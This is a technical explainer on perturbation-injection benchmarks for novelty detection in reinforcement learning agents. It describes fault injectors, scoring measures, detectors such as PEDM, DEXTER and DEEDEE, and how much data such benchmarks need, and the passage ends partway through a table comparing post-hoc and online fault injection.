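# Benchmarks that inject perturbations to test novelty detection in reinforcement learning agents

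## What a perturbation-injection benchmark consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts learns behaviour that earns more reward. It trains only on the conditions that occur in that environment. A robot that learned to walk with working sensors and new joints may later have to walk with a dead sensor or a worn joint, and its training does not guarantee how it will behave then. Novelty detection uses an agent's data to decide whether its situation differs from training, so that a person or a simpler controller can step in.

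A perturbation-injection benchmark tests detectors, the programs that detect novelty. Experimenters take a trained agent, let it act normally, and then deliberately introduce a fault, such as corrupting a sensor, blurring the images, or changing the gravity. Because they chose when the fault began, they know whether it was present at each time step and can score the detector's output accordingly.

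### One agent and one broken sensor

In CartPole, a standard practice task, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each time step the agent receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent chooses a push using its policy, the trained rule that turns observations into actions. The simulator then computes where the cart and pole move and gives a reward of 1 if the pole is still up.

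A transition is one cycle of interaction between the agent and the simulator, consisting of the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. The state is the physical situation inside the simulator, and the observation is what the agent receives. In undisturbed CartPole, the two are the same. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one episode, which is one attempt from start to finish.

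Suppose the angle sensor fails at step 100 and reads zero from then on. The observation no longer matches the state. When the pole leans to the right, the policy receives an angle of zero and pushes as it would for an upright pole. The laws of motion stay the same, but the trajectory soon changes because the wrong pushes move the cart and pole into positions they would not otherwise have reached. The fault may also be hard to spot at first, because a good policy keeps the angle close to zero and the false reading is therefore nearly right. The best clue is that the angular velocity keeps changing while the angle reading stays at zero.

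Benchmarks built for image classifiers do not carry over to reinforcement learning, mainly because an agent's policy helps produce its own future inputs, while a classifier's inputs come from outside. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) stresses this feedback loop. Because of it, a fault can show up in what happens next even when no single observation looks strange.

### The five parts

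A benchmark of this kind needs a trained policy, nominal data, an injector, labels for the time steps and a scoring rule.

The first component is a trained policy, which then stays frozen. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) trained one good policy per environment, because an agent that falls over immediately leaves too short a trajectory to monitor. Mittag and colleagues ran the same saved policy for a moon-landing task in every normal and perturbed episode.

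Nominal trajectories are those the frozen policy produces in the unperturbed environment. They are the detector's only evidence of normal operation. Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 nominal trajectories per environment, while Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector has no access to the simulator and works only from trajectory records, roughly as a monitoring program would in the field.

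An injector is code that applies one kind of perturbation. It needs an onset, t\*, which is the time step when the perturbation begins, and a severity, which controls how large the perturbation is. Severity in OOD-RL-Bench runs from 0 to 1, but its unit depends on the injector. For sensor dropout, the injector sets each reading to zero with a probability of 0.8 times the severity, or 80% at full severity.

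Benchmarks can inject perturbations after an episode or during it. Post-hoc injection alters a stored trajectory. For example, experimenters might overwrite the pole angle with zeros from step 100 of a finished CartPole episode, leaving the cart's recorded behavior unchanged. Online injection applies the fault while the agent is acting, so the policy receives the zeros and reacts to them. Danesh and Fern inject online, corrupting observations before passing them to the policy. Mittag and colleagues inject their sensor faults post hoc and their actuator and physics faults online. Two suites can therefore give detectors rather different data for faults with the same name.

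Every time step before the onset t\* is labelled 0, and every step from t\* onward is labelled 1. The labels record when the injector switched on, which may not be when the data began to look abnormal. For example, one injector in OOD-RL-Bench changes the physics gradually over 200 steps. The first of those steps are almost indistinguishable from normal running but are still labelled 1, so a detector that doesn't flag them is penalized.

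### From scores to measures

The scoring rule compares the detector's output with the labels. The detector gives each time step an anomaly score, with higher scores meaning more abnormal, and raises an alarm at every step whose score reaches a threshold. In an invented episode of ten steps, for example, the onset is at step 6 and the threshold is 55.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
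|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | 20 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm | – | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal time steps on which the detector raises an alarm. Here the detector raises an alarm on one of the five normal steps, step 4, so the rate is 20 per cent. Some papers instead report the share of normal episodes with at least one alarm, so a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the paper uses.

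Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the perturbation to the first alarm after it. Here the perturbation starts at step 6 and the alarm comes at step 7, so the delay is one step. Raising the threshold to 75 would remove the false alarm at step 4 but delay the first true alarm until step 8.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random abnormal step scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five abnormal and five normal steps make 25 pairs. The abnormal step scores higher in all except two of them, step 4 against steps 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. AUROC measures only ranking, so it leaves out, among other things, when an alarm would have sounded.

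Papers also report a few other measures. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal steps that trigger an alarm. Both shares are four of five here, so F1 is 0.8. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the same two shares across thresholds. The false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection is the share of normal steps that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set so that at least 95 per cent of abnormal steps do. In the invented episode, this requires lowering the threshold to 50, and the rate is again 20 per cent.

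### Observation and dynamics perturbations

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, divide perturbations by the part of the loop they change. An observation perturbation, which they call a sensory anomaly, changes the observations the agent receives but not the environment's dynamics, as with the dead angle sensor. A dynamics perturbation, which they call a semantic anomaly, changes the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Heavier gravity is the usual example. Danesh and Fern had already made much the same distinction between "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies.

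In code, the difference can be the order of two lines. Nasvytis and colleagues built one set of test environments in which the simulator computes the next state as usual and the program then adds noise to the copy sent to the agent, so the agent receives an inaccurate position for the pole. In a second set, the program adds the noise to the current state before the simulator computes the next one, so the noise changes the pole's actual position.

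Some faults don't fit the division neatly. A stuck actuator leaves the laws of motion unchanged, but the same command now leads to a different next state. For the policy, this amounts to a changed transition function, so *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) counts corrupted actions among the semantic anomalies. Despite its name, the "regime switch" injector in OOD-RL-Bench behaves as an observation perturbation, because it shifts and spreads the recorded states without rerunning the policy. Real events can also be both at once. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a hailstorm, in which ice disturbs a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

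The names for the task itself are even less consistent. "Out-of-distribution detection", "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" often mean the same thing. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the confusion to supervised learning, where each data point pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". Researchers can then distinguish a shift in the inputs from a shift in the labels, and the survey they draw on reserves "out-of-distribution detection" for one kind of label shift. An agent's training data contain no such labels, so these distinctions don't apply. Nasvytis and colleagues propose the term "generalized out-of-distribution detection" for detecting both observation and dynamics perturbations, which is what "novelty detection" means.

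Other authors used their own terms and definitions. Danesh and Fern coined "out-of-distribution dynamics detection", although half of their perturbations act on sensors. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, complained that the field had no common understanding of the term. They defined it as a severe perturbation of the Markov decision process, the formal description of an environment by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead defined the task as finding inputs on which the model is uncertain about its output.

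These definitions cover different cases. A network can be quite confident about an input unlike anything in its training. A slight change in gravity is hardly severe, but an injector will label every step after it as abnormal. A detector that does not flag the change fails the benchmark, though it is arguably right under Haider and colleagues' definition.

### The published suites

The suites use a small set of tasks, mostly from OpenAI Gym, a public library of practice environments, or its successor, Gymnasium.

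- CartPole: balance a hinged pole by pushing the cart beneath it.
- Acrobot: swing a hanging two-link arm up to a given height, with a motor only at the middle joint.
- Pendulum: swing a single rod upright and hold it there, choosing the torque from a continuous range.
- LunarLander: set a spacecraft down on a pad by firing its main and side engines.
- Reacher: bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target.
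- Pusher: use a robot arm to push an object to a goal position.
- HalfCheetah: make a flat, two-legged body run forward.
- Pong: play the Atari game from its screen images.

Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid are also simulated bodies that must move without falling. Breakout is another Atari game, and MinAtar is a set of miniature Atari games.

The earliest tests came before any shared benchmark suite. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) examined whether estimates of an agent's uncertainty could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and they had to build their own test environments. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro cite this as a sign that the field needed a benchmark. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew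 (2026) expanded OOD-RL-Bench from one environment to six in November 2026.

| Suite | Year | Environments | Perturbations | Change comes mid-episode? | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | 2019 | Grid world; LunarLander variant | Environments that differ from the training one | No | F1 |
| Danesh and Fern | 2021 | Acrobot, CartPole, LunarLander; Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D | Four observation, four dynamics | Yes, at a random step | AUROC, delay, false alarm rate (time steps) |
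| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | 2021 | CartPole, Pendulum, Pong | Dynamics in the first two; image corruption in Pong | No | AUROC |
| Haider and colleagues | 2023 | CartPole, HalfCheetah, Pusher, Reacher | Dynamics: altered actions, body mass, outside forces, gravity | Apparently, at a random step | AUROC |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | 2024 | CartPole, Acrobot, Reacher; a pure noise series | Noise that becomes correlated over time, in observations or in states | Yes, at a random step | AUROC, delay |
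| Mittag and colleagues, OOD-RL-Bench | 2026 | LunarLander | Nine injectors: five post hoc, four online | Yes, at step 166 of 500 | AUROC, AUPRC, F1, delay, false alarm rate at 95% detection |
| Mittag and colleagues, extension | 2026 | LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid, MinAtar Breakout | The same nine, four of them usable in all six environments | Yes, one third of the way through | AUROC, AUPRC, delay, false alarm rates |

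The entry for Haider and colleagues includes "apparently" because it relies on Nasvytis and colleagues, who present their own random-onset procedure as following the Haider suite and the one by Danesh and Fern. The two 2026 entries compute AUROC by matched-time comparison, which compares scores in a perturbed run with scores at the same time steps of an unperturbed run.

The timing column matters because it affects what a benchmark can measure. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro alter the environment for the whole episode, so there is no onset from which to measure a delay, and the detector only has to distinguish altered episodes from normal ones. A mid-episode change is closer to a part failing during operation, and it lets experimenters measure how soon the detector responds.

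Tasks with the same name can also differ between benchmarks, because the simulated bodies run on a physics engine and two are in common use, Bullet and MuJoCo. Danesh and Fern used Bullet for Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and their released code, *Anomalous RL Environments*, lists the same four under PyBullet. The extension by Mittag and colleagues runs HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid in MuJoCo. The Ant observation has 28 numbers in Danesh and Fern's benchmark and 27 in the extension, so Ant scores from the two are not directly comparable.

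Nasvytis and colleagues cite Gym for Reacher without naming an engine, but they probably used MuJoCo, because Gym's own Reacher runs on it. The engine Haider and colleagues used for HalfCheetah, Pusher and Reacher can't be determined from the task names alone, because HalfCheetah exists for both engines. The remaining tasks use neither engine. CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum need only a few equations of motion, LunarLander uses a small two-dimensional engine called Box2D, Pong runs in an Atari emulator, and MinAtar and the grid world are simple standalone programs.

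## Choosing the detectors to test

A detector scores anomalies by comparing part of a trajectory with nominal data. That part can be a single observation, the step from one state to the next, or a window of recent readings. If a fault doesn't change that part, the detector will miss the fault, even with more training data. The choice of part greatly affects whether a detector can catch a fault like the dead angle sensor in CartPole, which reads zero from step 100 onward.

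### Single observations

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation lies from the nominal average, allowing for how much each reading normally varies and which readings vary together. The detector computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the nominal observations, then scores each new observation xₜ:

zₜ = (xₜ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (xₜ − μ)

The term λI adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that the matrix has an inverse. For a single reading, and ignoring λ, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several readings, the score also depends on the correlations between them. Suppose two readings each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The score is 4.2 if both are 2, but 80 if one is 2 and the other is −2, because the two normally rise and fall together.

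The dead angle sensor is a bad case for this detector because its false reading of zero is close to the average. The detector's score may even fall when the sensor fails.

The formula also treats the nominal data as a single cloud. In LunarLander, the craft spends part of an episode in flight and part standing on the pad. The mean can fall between the two, at a combination of readings that never occurs in normal running but gets a score of zero. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump on every nominal observation xᵢ and adding the bumps up:

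p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h), zₜ = −log(p̂(xₜ) + ε)

Here n is the number of nominal observations, d the number of readings in each, K the shape of the bump and h its width. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If h is too small, new but normal observations look abnormal, and if it is too large, the bumps blur together and hide faults. The method also gets worse as d grows, because the nominal observations lie too far apart to fill the space.

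Both detectors ignore the order of the observations. Mittag and colleagues point out that neither can therefore detect their observation-delay injector, which replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, because every delayed observation is itself nominal. Experimenters can capture some of the order by scoring longer vectors, such as the state, action and next state together, but this makes the problem of many dimensions worse.

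Another group of detectors uses the agent's own networks. Many agents choose actions by estimating Q-values, the total future reward to expect after each action. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro obtain several estimates for the same observation and use their spread as the anomaly score:

uₜ = √( (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(sₜ, a) − Q̄(sₜ, a))² )

Qₖ is the k-th of K estimates and Q̄ is their average. The estimates should agree where the agent had plenty of training data and differ where it had little. Monte Carlo dropout gets the different estimates by switching off random neurons on each pass through the network, and DropConnect by switching off random connections. An ensemble gets them from several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. For Pendulum, where actions are continuous, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro use the spread of the chosen action.

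This score depends only on the current observation. If gravity doubles, the score stays the same until the agent reaches states it rarely visited in training. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also discuss the opposite case, where the transition is ordinary but the value is uncertain. They argue that the uncertainty then comes from states further ahead, since a Q-value includes later rewards. A benchmark would count an alarm at that point as false, though the alarm might be a useful early warning.

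Using the agent's networks also means changing the agent. Dropout has to be active during training, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro had trouble finding a dropout rate at which their agents still learned the task. Ensembles gave reliable results in a follow-up by Sedlmeier and colleagues, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but concrete dropout, in which the network learns its own dropout rate, did not.

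### Prediction errors

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider and colleagues introduced, predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It consists of several neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the nominal transitions. Each network outputs a bell-shaped distribution over next states. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, the detector draws K samples from each of the M networks and keeps only the smallest error:

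zₜ = minₘ,ₖ ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

where ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾ is the k-th sample from network m. Taking the minimum allows for natural randomness. If a reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in normal running, some sample will probably fall near whichever value occurs. The price is that in an unfamiliar state the networks may disagree and scatter their samples widely, and one of them may land near the true next state by luck.

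PEDM takes the action as an input, so it can detect an actuator that does not follow its commands. For example, the model may predict the effect of a push to the left when the cart actually moves right. The action is also the main clue to an observation delay, because delayed readings follow one another as normal readings do but no longer match the actions recorded beside them.

PEDM cannot detect unfamiliar states where the physics is still predictable. The cart's position does not enter CartPole's equations of motion, so a model may predict the motion well at positions the agent never visited in training. In the extension of OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues identify this gap and address it by adding a detector that applies Mahalanobis distance to the state and action together.

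PEDM is also weak at detecting slowly varying sensor errors, as Nasvytis and colleagues predicted. Suppose the cart moves from 1.00 to 1.02 metres while the position sensor reads 0.30 too high at the first step and 0.29 too high at the next. The readings are 1.30 and 1.31, the model predicts 1.32, and the prediction error is only 0.01. If the sensor error had instead jumped from +0.30 to −0.20, the prediction error would have been 0.50. The dead angle sensor causes much the same problem. PEDM may register a jump at step 100, when the angle reading drops to zero, but after that it predicts an angle near zero and receives zero.

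Ensemble disagreement, which both 2026 suites include, uses a similar set of networks but scores only the spread of their predictions, without comparing them with the actual next state. When gravity changes but the state is still familiar, the networks make the same wrong prediction, so the score stays low.

The recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN, of Danesh and Fern forecasts from past observations alone. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. The network takes a share, say 30 per cent, and outputs the matching quantile of the next reading, so feeding in random shares produces random samples of that reading. A memory cell carries information forward from earlier steps. To forecast several steps ahead, the program feeds each sampled observation back in as though it had really occurred. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual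 observation oₜ:

Aₜ = (1 / (M e)) Σᵢ |oₜ − ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|₁

The bars denote the sum of absolute errors over all readings. Danesh and Fern use e = 5 models and M = 8 samples from each, which gives 40 forecasts per step. Averaging the errors has a drawback that PEDM avoids by taking the minimum. If a reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, half of even the best forecasts miss by 1, so the score is around 0.5 in normal running and a real fault is harder to detect above that baseline.

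Danesh and Fern tested forecasts made 1, 10 and 20 steps ahead. Longer horizons suit slow faults. If a sensor drifts by 0.001 per step, a one-step forecast starts from a reading that already contains nearly all of the drift, so it misses by about 0.001, while a 20-step forecast misses by about 0.02. But forecasting errors also build up over 20 steps and can hide this difference. Danesh and Fern write that the detection delay must be at least as long as the horizon. Their formula does not require this for a sudden fault, because the forecast for the first faulty step was made before the fault began, so the score can rise immediately. The delays they measured still grew with the horizon.

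RIQN does not need the actions because the policy is frozen and past observations largely determine what it will do. However, RIQN therefore models the agent and the environment together, so each new policy requires new forecasting networks. Without the actions, it also cannot compare a command with its result, so once an observation delay has set in, the delayed readings look like a normal sequence.

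Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler predictor, ACTI-Forward. They built it as a control for a detector that also predicted backwards in time, and the backward model turned out to bring no measurable benefit. ACTI-Forward uses one network to predict the change in state from the current state and action. Its raw score is

iₜ = −log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where q is the probability density that the model assigns to the actual next state. Since the model treats its errors as Gaussian, this is the Mahalanobis distance of the prediction error, apart from a constant and a factor of one half. The detector then subtracts the average nominal score for the same time step, divides by the standard deviation there, takes the absolute value and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

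The absolute value matters for the dead sensor, which is easier to predict than a working one. ACTI-Forward treats an unusually small error as abnormal, whereas PEDM treats it as normal. This signal is limited, though, because an error cannot fall below zero. Correcting for the time step relies on episodes that pass through the same phases at roughly the same times, so it doesn't suit a robot in continuous operation, which has no matching time steps to compare.

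### Reconstruction errors and the conformal guarantee

Prashant and colleagues try to cover unfamiliar states and changed dynamics with a single score. They use conditional variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress the next state into a short code and then rebuild it, with the current state as an extra input. Such a network rebuilds the next state accurately if it often saw similar pairs of states in training. The detector has five of these networks, and each gives a reconstruction error:

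rᵢ = (1/d) ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝᵢ‖², i = 1, …, 5

where ŝᵢ is the next state as rebuilt by network i and d is the number of readings.

The alarm rule comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from held-out data to guarantee an error rate. Prashant and colleagues run the agent in the training environment for M more steps, collect the 5M reconstruction errors and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position δ × 5M, where the user chooses δ between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

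The guarantee is weak because it allows a high false positive rate. For a promised detection rate of 95 per cent, δ is 0.05, and the threshold is set so that only 5 per cent of normal reconstructions have errors below it. A single network would therefore flag about 95 per cent of normal transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers this to about 77 per cent (0.95⁵) if their errors are independent. The reduction is smaller if the errors are correlated. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false positive rate.

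The promised detection rate also depends on abnormal transitions producing errors at least as large as normal ones, which a calibration set of normal data cannot establish. Even if they do, requiring the five networks to agree can push the rate below 1 − δ. Normal data can, however, be used to limit false alarms. For example, a threshold at the 95th percentile would keep one network's false alarms to about 5 per cent of normal transitions, if normal operation resembles the calibration run.

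The score can also miss abnormal states, because each network receives the state it has to rebuild, and a flexible network may rebuild abnormal states accurately too. Mittag and colleagues list this as the main limitation of the plain autoencoder in OOD-RL-Bench.

### Windows of recent readings

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, treats each reading as a separate time series and makes no predictions. At every step, it uses the tsfresh software library to compute statistics on the last ten values of each reading. These include the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and measures of how regular the series is. There are 794 statistics per window, according to Aljaafari and colleagues, and many must be redundant because they all come from the same ten values.

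An isolation forest then scores the statistics. This algorithm splits the nominal data again and again at random values of random statistics, and counts how many splits it takes to leave a given point on its own. Unusual points need few splits and get high scores. DEXTER has one forest per reading and averages their scores:

Aₜ = (1/m) Σⱼ Fⱼ(φ(xⱼ,ₜ₋₉, …, xⱼ,ₜ))

where m is the number of readings, φ computes the statistics and Fⱼ is the forest for reading j.

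The dead angle sensor is an easy case for this approach, because a working sensor almost never produces ten identical values in a row. But the score is an average over all readings, so a single dead sensor affects it less when there are more readings. The angle is one of four readings in CartPole, while a dead sensor in the Humanoid task in the extension of OOD-RL-Bench would contribute only one forty-fifth of the score. DEXTER also misses faults that show only in the relation between readings, such as two sensors swapping signals of similar shape. Nasvytis and colleagues list such cross-dimensional features as future work. The score also ignores actions, so DEXTER does not detect an observation delay once it has set in.

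Aljaafari and colleagues keep the windows and the forests in DEEDEE but replace the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the latest value and the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−D / σ²), D = Σᵢ (xₜ − xₜ₋ᵢ)², i = 1, …, 9

The constants s and σ set the scale. For the dead sensor, all ten values are equal, so D is zero and k takes its largest possible value, s.

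Aljaafari and colleagues do not describe either statistic as related to time or explain why DEEDEE can detect noise that becomes correlated over time. When noise is uncorrelated, the latest value differs from earlier ones as much as any two random draws do, and D in the formula averages 18 times the variance of the noise. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before and the overall variance is the same, the average falls to about 4 times the variance. The similarity therefore responds to correlation over time, which may explain why DEEDEE can detect this noise.

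DEEDEE is otherwise mostly insensitive to the order of the values. Shuffling the nine earlier values changes neither the mean nor D, so the detector cannot distinguish a steady rise from the same numbers in a jumbled order. Like DEXTER, it also does not account for actions or for relations between readings. Its σ needs tuning too, and if experimenters tune it on perturbed episodes, the detector gains information about the faults that it would not have in the field.

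### Adding up scores with CUSUM

The detectors above can all miss a fault that raises the score only slightly at each step. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over time:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the anomaly score, ν its nominal average and k an allowance for ordinary fluctuation, called the slack. The sum starts at zero and never drops below it, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold h. With ν = 20, k = 5 and h = 60, five steps might look like this:

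| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score eₜ | 22 | 30 | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Excess, eₜ − 25 | −3 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Running sum gₜ | 0 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Alarm | – | – | – | – | yes |

If the detector instead compared each score separately with a threshold of 55, it would raise no alarm. CUSUM is less useful for a brief fault, which ends before the sum builds up, and for a lasting fault that raises the average score by less than the slack. As written, it also does not detect drops in the score, which PEDM may produce after a sensor stops working.

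The CUSUM recursion differs between suites. Danesh and Fern apply it to RIQN scores with a slack of 0.0018 and a threshold of 0.01. Both values are in the units of their anomaly score, so they do not carry over to other detectors. DEXTER+C, the CUSUM version of DEXTER, has no slack, so ordinary fluctuations can add up during a long episode. Nasvytis and colleagues compensate by setting the threshold from the largest sums in held-out nominal episodes, aiming for false alarms in 1 per cent of episodes.

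Their printed algorithm resets the sum at zero when running the detector but not when setting the threshold. Without the reset, the final sum in the example above would be 62 instead of 65. This inconsistency makes the thresholds too low, so the real false alarm rate can exceed the target.

### A minimal set of baselines

In OOD-RL-Bench, three detectors each performed best on some of the injectors, as expected, since each misses different kinds of perturbation. A new benchmark can cover most of these gaps with three baselines that need little compute, all fitted on the same nominal trajectories.

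| Baseline | Faults it is there to detect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on state and action together | Unfamiliar states, even with predictable physics | Order of events |
| ACTI-Forward | Changed physics, stuck actuators, delayed observations | Predictable motion in unfamiliar states |
| DEEDEE | Frozen sensors, noise that becomes correlated over time | Actions, relations between readings |

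PEDM is worth adding for continuity, because nearly every comparison since 2023 includes it. Mittag and colleagues report that it is slower than the two-model detector from which ACTI-Forward derives, taking 222 microseconds per transition against 1.7. DEXTER can replace DEEDEE if training time does not matter. On the same 45 episodes, Aljaafari and colleagues trained DEEDEE in about two seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes. RIQN is harder to justify as a default, since it needs a separate network for every reading and neither 2026 suite includes it. An ensemble over the agent's Q-values makes sense where experimenters can retrain the agent and want to know whether it has learned to handle its current situation.

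All three baselines could still miss a sensor that drifts very slowly within its normal range, so each should also be run with CUSUM. Every detector should get the same treatment, because accumulating scores over time can matter more than how each score is computed. When Mittag and colleagues ablated their own detector, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to its AUROC at medium severity, while including the actions added about 0.010 across all severities. If only one detector's scores are smoothed, the difference between detectors may therefore be mostly due to the smoothing.

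## Preparing the agent, the normal data and the way faults are applied

### A competent policy that stays fixed

A benchmark needs a competent agent because an agent that fails early leaves a shorter record. This happened even with trained agents in Chobanov's (2023) master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. F1 was above 0.97 when the pole in CartPole suddenly became 40 per cent longer, but it fell for even longer poles. The agents dropped those poles so quickly that few abnormal steps were recorded, which affected F1 because it depends on the balance of normal and abnormal steps.

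Danesh and Fern ran pilot tests and excluded faults that make the agent crash almost at once, because such crashes are trivial to detect and the aim is to raise an alarm before a disaster. The choice of faults therefore depends on the policy, since a more robust agent would have survived stronger faults.

The policy also has to stay fixed. If the agent kept learning, its behaviour would change for reasons unrelated to the fault, and a detector might flag those changes. Mittag and colleagues trained their LunarLander agent for 210,000 steps and then froze it. It averaged a return of about 230 over 30 episodes, enough to count as solving the task.

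Nasvytis and colleagues instead trained a separate policy for each noise level. In their tests the noise is present from the first step, and only its correlation over time changes at the onset. They call noise light, medium or strong if an agent trained with it earns about 1, 25 or 50 per cent less reward than one trained without it. Scores at different noise levels therefore come from different agents, some much less capable than others, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the noise from that of the policy. They left Acrobot out of the dynamics tests because training on it gave inconsistent policies.

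If a benchmark uses only one policy per environment, its results may not hold for another equally good agent. For example, two LunarLander agents could both average 230, one descending in a straight line and the other drifting and correcting late. The first agent's normal data would vary less, so a small fault would stand out more. Mittag and colleagues list their single policy as a limitation. To address it, experimenters would have to train several agents from different random starting points, refit the detectors for each, and report how much the scores vary between agents. Running more episodes with the same agent would not measure that variation.

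### How many episodes

The amount of data differs enormously between studies.

| Study | Episodes for fitting detectors | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | 10,000 per environment | 1,000 per environment and fault type |
| Chobanov | 200, plus 50 for validation | 50 perturbed and 50 normal; in CartPole, 200 perturbed |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | 45 | 100 |
| Mittag and colleagues | 30 | 20 per injector |

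Danesh and Fern have 56,000 perturbed trajectories across seven environments and eight fault types. Aljaafari and colleagues fit DEEDEE on fewer than 50 episodes and tune it on another 100. Their description of the training data is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the training episodes also contain the fault, which would teach the detectors to treat the fault as normal. A replication could avoid this by fitting the detectors only on unperturbed episodes.

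A small fitting set can miss rare but normal events. If the lander bounces on touchdown in one normal episode out of 50, a set of 30 episodes has a 55 per cent chance of containing no bounces, and the detector may later flag a harmless bounce. A set of 10,000 episodes would contain about 200 with a bounce.

Twenty test episodes are enough to distinguish an easy fault from a hard one, but may not be enough to rank detectors with similar scores. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detector reaches an AUROC of 0.999 on sensor noise and 0.697 on delayed observations, a gap too large to be due to chance. When the lander's movements suddenly become larger than its engines should produce, PEDM scores 0.927 and a detector based on window statistics scores 0.899. With 20 episodes, that difference of 0.028 is statistically clear only if the difference between the two detectors has a standard deviation below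 about 0.06 across episodes.

The variation can be much larger than that. Mittag and colleagues also scored unperturbed episodes as though a fault had begun at step 166. The standard deviation of AUROC between episodes ranged from 0.12 to 0.26, depending on the detector. For CUSUM, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 0.74. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so increasing the number from 20 to 1,000 would reduce it from 0.21 to about 0.03. Scores close to 1 vary less than those from these unperturbed runs, but the figures suggest that 20 episodes are too few to rank detectors with similar scores.

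A large number of time steps can make results look more precise than they are. Twenty episodes with 334 abnormal steps each yield 6,680 scores, but neighbouring steps are so alike that the scores are far from independent. Mittag and colleagues therefore compute their intervals by bootstrapping whole episodes. They repeatedly draw a random set of episodes, with some appearing more than once, and see how much the average changes. The best way to compare two detectors is to take the difference between them within each episode and bootstrap those differences.

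Verifying a low false alarm rate takes the most data. If a detector raises no alarm in 20 normal episodes, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent of episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. Nasvytis and colleagues set a target of below 1 per cent for DEXTER+C, and showing that a detector meets it would take about 300 normal episodes without an alarm.

### Editing a recording or rerunning the agent

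Post-hoc injection edits a finished recording, while online injection lets the agent react to the fault. With an online sensor fault, the injector corrupts the copy of the state sent to the policy, the policy chooses an action from that copy, and the simulator executes the action.

Suppose the tilt sensor in LunarLander starts reading zero at step 166, when the craft is leaning by 0.10 radians. The two methods might then produce the following records.

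| | Post-hoc | Online |
|---|---|---|
| True tilt at step 166 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tilt the policy receives | 0.10 | 0 |
| Action | Side engine, to straighten the craft | Main engine, to slow the descent |
| What the craft does | Straightens and lands normally | Stays tilted, so the main engine pushes it sideways |
| Tilt in the record | 0 | 0 |
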